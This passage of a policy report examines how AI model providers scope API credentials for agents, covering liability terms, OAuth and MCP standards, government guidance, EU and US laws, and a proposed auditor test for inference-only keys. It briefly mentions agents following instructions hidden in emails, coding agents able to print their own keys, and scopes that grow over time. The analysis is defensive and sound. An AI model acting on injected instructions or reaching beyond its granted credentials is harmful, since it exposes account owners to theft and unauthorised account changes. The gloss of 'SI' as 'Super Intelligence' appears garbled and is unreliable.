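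The arguments therefore support this duty only in a modified form. A provider should keep inference and account management on separate credentials and require a deliberate step before any program can get administrative access. Anthropic requires such a step for its `org:admin` scope, but not for an administrator's unbound key. It could require the step for those keys too without deciding which programs count as agents.

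### Paying for misuse

Customers currently bear most of the losses. Anthropic's commercial terms limit each party's liability for damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost data and lost profits. Under these terms, a customer who had paid $180 a month, like the Mexican team in the Gemini theft, could recover at most $2,160. For products in beta, which included Anthropic's hosted agents in late 2026, the *Service Specific Terms* limit liability to $1,000 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is less.

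The May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement also limited liability to 12 months' payments, with an exception for gross negligence. The limit didn't apply to the customer's bill, and fees were non-refundable unless the law or the agreement provided otherwise. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, reports that a newer agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, so some of these details may have changed. The version OpenAI (2026) offers to US government buyers, approved in April, still makes customers responsible for all activity under their accounts.

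Making providers pay for every misuse of a broad key would give them a strong reason to offer narrower keys, but it would give customers less reason to protect the keys they hold. A developer might leave a key in a public webpage if somebody else would pay the bill. Schneier argues in *Information Security and Externalities* that neither the software vendor nor the network owner should bear all the liability for an attack, and says the network owner bears all of it now.

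One way to divide the loss is by how much of it a narrow key would have prevented. In the earlier example, a thief spends $17,280 with an ordinary key, or $172,800 with a key that can also raise the rate limit. If the provider had offered no way to run the model without that power, it would pay the $155,520 difference and the customer would pay the first $17,280. If the provider had offered a narrow key and clearly warned the customer about the broad one, the customer would pay the full $172,800.

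Under this rule, providers would owe nothing for most of the stolen keys described earlier, because the thieves only ran models. Someone else may still be responsible. Railway's promise to cover its customers' unrefunded AI charges is fair under the cheapest cost avoider principle, because the intruder took the keys from Railway's systems.

The rule would be harder to apply to stolen data or deleted files, because the two sides would have to agree on what the files were worth. They would also need records of what the thief did, and the provider holds most of those. These problems make the case for requiring providers to bear losses much weaker than the case for requiring them to offer narrow credentials or warn customers. The case for liability is strongest where a provider offered no narrow credentials, or added permissions to an existing key without telling customers.

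Insurance might cover some of the remaining losses. In a Google Cloud preview program with the insurers Munich Re and Allianz, customers can share data about the security of their cloud accounts to get a quote. If insurers charged less for agents with narrow keys, customers would have a financial reason to use such keys even when the provider's contract leaves the losses with the customer.

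## Which standards and laws could require narrow credentials

As of early December 2026, none of the main technical standards or AI laws requires a model provider to offer inference-only credentials. Many recommend least privilege for agents, but most of this advice is for the company that runs the agent rather than the provider. General cybersecurity laws come closer to such a requirement than AI laws do, but it is often unclear whether they apply to a hosted API.

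### OAuth

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the standards for OAuth, a system for delegating access. Companies follow IETF standards voluntarily unless a contract or regulator requires it. In these standards, "MUST" in capitals marks a requirement, while "SHOULD" marks something a company may skip for a good reason.

The core OAuth specification (Hardt, 2012) likewise leaves the meaning of each scope to the server that issues the tokens, and no OAuth standard defines an inference scope for all providers. If a program requests a token without naming a scope, the server must either apply a default scope or refuse the request, and it should document any default. A provider can therefore comply even if its default scope grants full access.

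*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, by Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, is stricter. It recommends that a token have only the privileges its use requires, limited to certain resources and actions. Every server that accepts the token should check, on each request, that it covers the requested action on the requested resource.

Anthropic's default for federated tokens, `workspace:developer`, is hard to reconcile with this advice when a program only runs a model. But the advice applies to OAuth access tokens, not static API keys, so a provider could follow it fully and still give broad keys to every customer who doesn't use federation.

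Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, describe a more precise alternative to scopes. A program sends a structured list of what it wants to do, and the server can grant exactly that. An agent that needs a model and one stored file might send:

```
[
  {"type": "https://example.org/model-api",
   "actions": ["run"],
   "datatypes": ["models"]},
  {"type": "https://example.org/model-api",
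   "actions": ["read"],
   "identifier": "file-17"}
]
```

Anthropic's scopes can't express this.

An entry in this format can grant more than intended, because it grants every combination of the values in it. Suppose an agent needs only to read files and delete batches. A single entry with the actions "read" and "delete" and the data types "files" and "batches" would also let it read batches and delete files. The agent needs two separate entries to avoid these extra permissions.

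The web address in the example is made up. Each server defines its own types and must reject any it doesn't recognise, but the standard recommends naming a type with a web address when several companies' servers will share it. If model providers agreed on a type for inference, the same request would work at all of them, but no such type seems to exist yet.

There is also no standard way to determine whether one of these requests is broader than another, because the meaning of the fields depends on the API. An auditor has to test a credential to find out how narrow it is.

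### Protocols for agents

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, has authorization rules for the connection between an agent's software and a tool server. The rules don't cover the agent's calls to its model, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes them as optional even for tool connections. It also recommends that programs that start a tool on the same machine and communicate with it directly skip the rules and take credentials from the environment. Environment variables are also where the Railway intruder found customers' AI keys.

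When a program connects to a tool over the web, it should request only the scopes it needs. If it tries something its token doesn't allow, the tool server should return a 403 error that lists the missing scopes. The program can then request a new token, which should cover

*S*ₙ₊₁ = *S*ₙ ∪ *M*ₙ

where *S*ₙ is the set of scopes the program has already requested and *M*ₙ is the set in the latest error. An agent that starts with `files:read` and needs `files:write` once will then ask for both each time it steps up again. This spares users from approving the same scope twice, but the set only grows, and an agent that runs for weeks could end up with most of what the server offers.

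An inference-only credential shouldn't gain permissions on request. If an agent that only needs a model asks for more access, the provider should refuse and let an administrator decide whether the agent needs a different key. MCP allows this, since a program acting on its own behalf may abandon the request after a permission error.

The IETF draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to covering model providers, because it treats the model as one of the things an agent needs permission to use. The draft, whose six authors work for companies including OpenAI, AWS and Okta, calls static API keys "an antipattern for agent identity" because a key doesn't show who is using it and is hard to replace. It says every agent should have its own identity and recommends short-lived credentials, which the model itself must never be able to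 read. A coding agent that can print its own API key breaks that rule, while a vault like Corvic's is designed to satisfy it.

The draft is meant to be informational and binds nobody. By September 2026 an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with its own version, so it may gain influence. But replacing static keys with short-lived tokens wouldn't necessarily narrow what a credential can do, as Anthropic's default scope shows.

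Another draft could make narrow tokens harder to audit. Parecki (2026) proposes that a server approve a wider scope in advance and attach it to a refresh token, which a program uses to get new access tokens. The program could then widen its access when needed without further approval. This is convenient for planned work, but an agent with a narrow access token might also hold a refresh token that it can use to get a broad one.

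### Guidance from governments and security groups

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started a project on agents' identities in February 2026. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, ask how to apply least privilege to an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. They list OAuth and MCP among the standards they might use. They plan to start with agents inside companies and may cover individuals' agents later.

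Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that NIST received more than 600 formal responses. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments, with no fixed deadline. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI.) NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide, which companies would not have to follow.

In a later NIST post, *Back to the Future*, two of the project's staff object that API keys give "broad, unscoped access" and recommend short-lived, tightly scoped tokens instead. The objection is too sweeping, because OpenAI's Restricted keys and Modular's "Model access" keys are static but scoped. The post is more convincing when it concludes that, for consumers, the secure option also has to be the easy one, which is a good argument for a preset that anyone can select.

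OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common security flaws, includes overprivileged identities and long-lived secrets in its 2025 top ten for "non-human identities", such as service accounts and API keys. Its top ten for agentic applications includes the abuse of identity and privilege. An agent with an administrator's unbound key would clearly fall under both the overprivileged identity entry and the agentic one. The lists are written for developers and security teams, who can use them to judge a provider's keys but can't change how those keys work.

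National cyber agencies also advise companies that adopt agents. Enterprise Security Tech reports that joint guidance from CISA and its partners recommends giving every agent a distinct identity with tightly scoped privileges. The guidance describes a compromised agent that approves payments or changes contracts while its actions look legitimate in the audit log. China's industry ministry goes further and recommends that organisations not let agents use administrator privileges.

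Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, recommends limiting the tools available to each agent. In May, participants at an international AI safety meeting hosted by Singapore divided responsibility for least privilege among several groups. They said agent developers should limit permissions to the current task and check each tool call before it runs. Deployers, the companies that use agents, should decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud platforms should supply isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

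Model providers got no comparable task for their APIs. This division includes them only if they sell their own agent product, which they should isolate. The omission is strange because people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were among the contributors, and only a provider can narrow its own keys.

### What the laws cover

| Law | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Relevant requirement |
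|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Main duties start on 11 December 2027 | Secure default configuration, protection from unauthorized access |
| EU NIS2 directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, including cloud computing | In force, through national laws | Access control policies, supply chain security |
| EU rules for cloud providers under NIS2 | Cloud providers and some other digital companies | In force | Least privilege, separate accounts for administration |
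| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations that handle personal data | In force | Security appropriate to the risk |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Developers of those models | In force | Cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure |
| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | In force | Publishing how they protect unreleased model weights |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's |

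The Cyber Resilience Act's wording fits a default scope best, but the Act probably doesn't cover an API sold on its own. It applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software and hardware. A remote service counts as part of a product if the product couldn't perform one of its functions without it and the manufacturer designed the service or took responsibility for its design. Customers install Codex on their computers, so the service behind it may well count. But when a customer's own program calls a model API, the provider has sold a service, not a product.

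Model providers also distribute software libraries for calling their APIs, and a regulator might treat such a library as a product that depends on the API behind it. A company that sells an agent as installable software will itself be a manufacturer, so it will need to ship the agent in a secure default configuration. It could have trouble defending setup instructions to create a key with full permissions. But the Act doesn't define a secure default in terms of API scopes, so much will depend on the supporting technical standards.

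NIS2 covers cloud computing services directly. The EU's 2024 rules for cloud providers require them to grant access rights on the principle of least privilege and to keep separate accounts for system administration. OpenAI's separate Admin keys follow the same idea, but an administrator's unbound key at Anthropic doesn't. However, the rules concern access to the provider's own systems and seem to be written for employees and suppliers. A regulator could argue that they also apply to a customer's API key, because it gives access to those systems. It is also unclear whether a company that sells only a model API counts as a cloud provider, though Amazon, Microsoft and Google certainly do.

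Customers have clearer duties. Hospitals and energy companies under NIS2 must control access and consider their suppliers' security practices. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and insurers to limit access to what their approved activities require, and New York's financial regulator has a similar rule for the companies it licenses. A bank that gives an agent a key to every file in a workspace might break such a rule, even if its provider offers nothing narrower. The bank could comply by giving the agent a key to an empty workspace or by using a gateway.

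If stored files contain personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation requires both the customer and a provider that processes the data on the customer's behalf to take security measures appropriate to the risk, considering the cost and the state of the art. As more providers offer inference-only keys, it becomes harder to argue that a broad key is appropriate for an agent that never opens a file. This argument doesn't apply to account limits or spending.

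AI laws mostly don't address credential scope. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect the model and its infrastructure, but the main concern is theft of the model. High-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will need suitable cybersecurity and automatic logs, though the European Commission proposed postponing these requirements in November 2025. An agent that drafts support emails usually wouldn't be high-risk.

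California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern catastrophic risks. They require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but neither sets rules for customers' keys. Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI by early December 2026. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws but didn't address credentials either.

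### A minimum requirement that an auditor could test

"Least privilege" is too vague to enforce by itself, because a provider and a customer can disagree about what an agent needs. A requirement for inference-only credentials can be much more specific:

1. Any customer can create an inference-only credential by choosing a single option, without an identity provider or a more expensive plan.
2. The credential can run models, list them and count tokens. The provider refuses every other operation, including attempts to reach stored data through a request to a model.
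3. The credential gains no other kind of access unless an administrator approves it.
4. The provider refuses further requests once spending reaches a cap, which the credential can't change. It publishes how far spending can overshoot.
5. The customer can see a log of every refused call, and the credential can't read or alter that log.

An auditor tests the preset by opening an ordinary account, selecting the option and sending a message to a model. Modular's "Model access" would probably pass. OpenAI would narrowly fail because the customer has to set a Restricted key's permissions one by one. Anthropic would fail because its inference scope requires an identity provider.

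Checking that the provider refuses everything else takes more work. The auditor sets up a test account containing a second member, some files, a finished batch and a record of an agent's session. For each operation in the API, the auditor first sends a request with a credential that should be allowed to make it. If the request succeeds, the auditor restores the account and sends the same request with the inference-only credential, which should get a 403 error. Without the successful request, a refusal might only mean that the auditor mistyped the request.

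The auditor should try every operation with the inference-only credential. Suppose an API has 150 operations, the credential is meant to allow only four, and the provider has accidentally left one of the other 146 open. An auditor who tries 40 of those 146 at random has a 27% chance of finding the open one. A script can try them all in minutes. The provider would have to supply a complete list of operations from its servers, because its public documentation may leave some out.

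Some leaks go through the model. The auditor can store a file containing a random phrase, put the file's ID in a message and ask the model to repeat the contents. If the model returns the phrase, the credential can read stored data. The auditor can run the same test on earlier responses, hosted document search and skills. Amazon's `AnthropicInferenceAccess` policy would fail before this stage because it allows direct downloads.

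To find out whether a credential's access can grow, the auditor changes the account around it, for example by enabling a new service in the project, promoting the credential's owner to administrator and adding a broader federation rule. The auditor then repeats the earlier tests and tries to exchange or refresh the credential for a broader one. Google's old Maps keys would have failed this test as soon as someone enabled Gemini. The credential's scope could still automatically include new endpoints that only run a model. The auditor would repeat the test after each major change to the API.

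To test the spending cap, the auditor sets a low limit, tries to raise it with the credential, and then runs the model as fast as the account allows until the provider refuses further requests. Spending should not exceed the cap by more than the margin the provider has published. The auditor should include paid tools such as web search, in case the provider bills them separately.

At the end, an administrator checks the log. If the script got 146 refusals, the log should contain 146 matching entries, each with the time, the credential's ID and the operation, but not the secret. The auditor then tries to read and delete those entries with the inference-only credential.

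A log of refused calls would also help customers detect attacks and adjust permissions. If a support agent's key is suddenly used to try to list the organisation's members, the agent may have followed instructions hidden in an email, or a thief may be testing the key. Refusals during normal work would show the customer that the agent needs a broader credential. If providers published anonymised totals, customers would have the first good evidence of how often narrow credentials block legitimate work.

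### Voluntary adoption, procurement and regulation

Voluntary adoption would be quickest. OpenAI could add a preset to a form that already has the necessary permissions, and Anthropic already enforces an inference-only scope for federated tokens. Providers could publish their test results and the test script so that customers could repeat the tests. But a voluntary promise, like CISA's Secure by Design pledge, is easy to weaken if nobody tests whether providers keep it.

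Large customers could put the five requirements in their contracts and ask for the test results before they buy. Banks and hospitals already have legal reasons to do this. US federal agencies buy many cloud services through FedRAMP, a security review based on NIST's catalogue of controls. The catalogue includes least privilege for users and for the programs that act for them, so a FedRAMP assessor could use the test results as evidence.

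A few buyers might be enough to justify building an inference-only key. If the key costs $300,000 to build, as in the earlier invented example, and the provider earns a 20% profit on its contracts, $1.5 million of business that depends on the feature would cover the cost. But the provider might then offer the key only on enterprise plans, as OpenRouter does with its short-lived inference tokens, which would leave out people who run agents at home.

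The UK already regulates credentials on consumer devices that connect to the internet. Since April 2024, it has banned universal default passwords on them, a rule specific enough for an inspector to check by examining the device. The EU could probably require narrow credentials without a new statute, because the European Commission can set technical requirements for cloud providers under NIS2. The Commission would first have to decide whether companies that sell only a model API count as cloud providers.

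A regulator would also have to justify the burden of a rule without any documented case of an agent using a model provider's key to change its owner's account. A detailed rule could become outdated when providers replace their endpoints, and small hosts would have to pay for audits even if their keys can only run models. On this evidence, a law requiring providers to offer a narrow key is easier to defend than one requiring them to make it the default.

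Procurement therefore looks like the best place to start, provided that buyers agree on one test. The case for regulation would be stronger if logs of refused calls showed agents regularly trying to manage accounts, or if providers offered narrow keys only to their largest customers.
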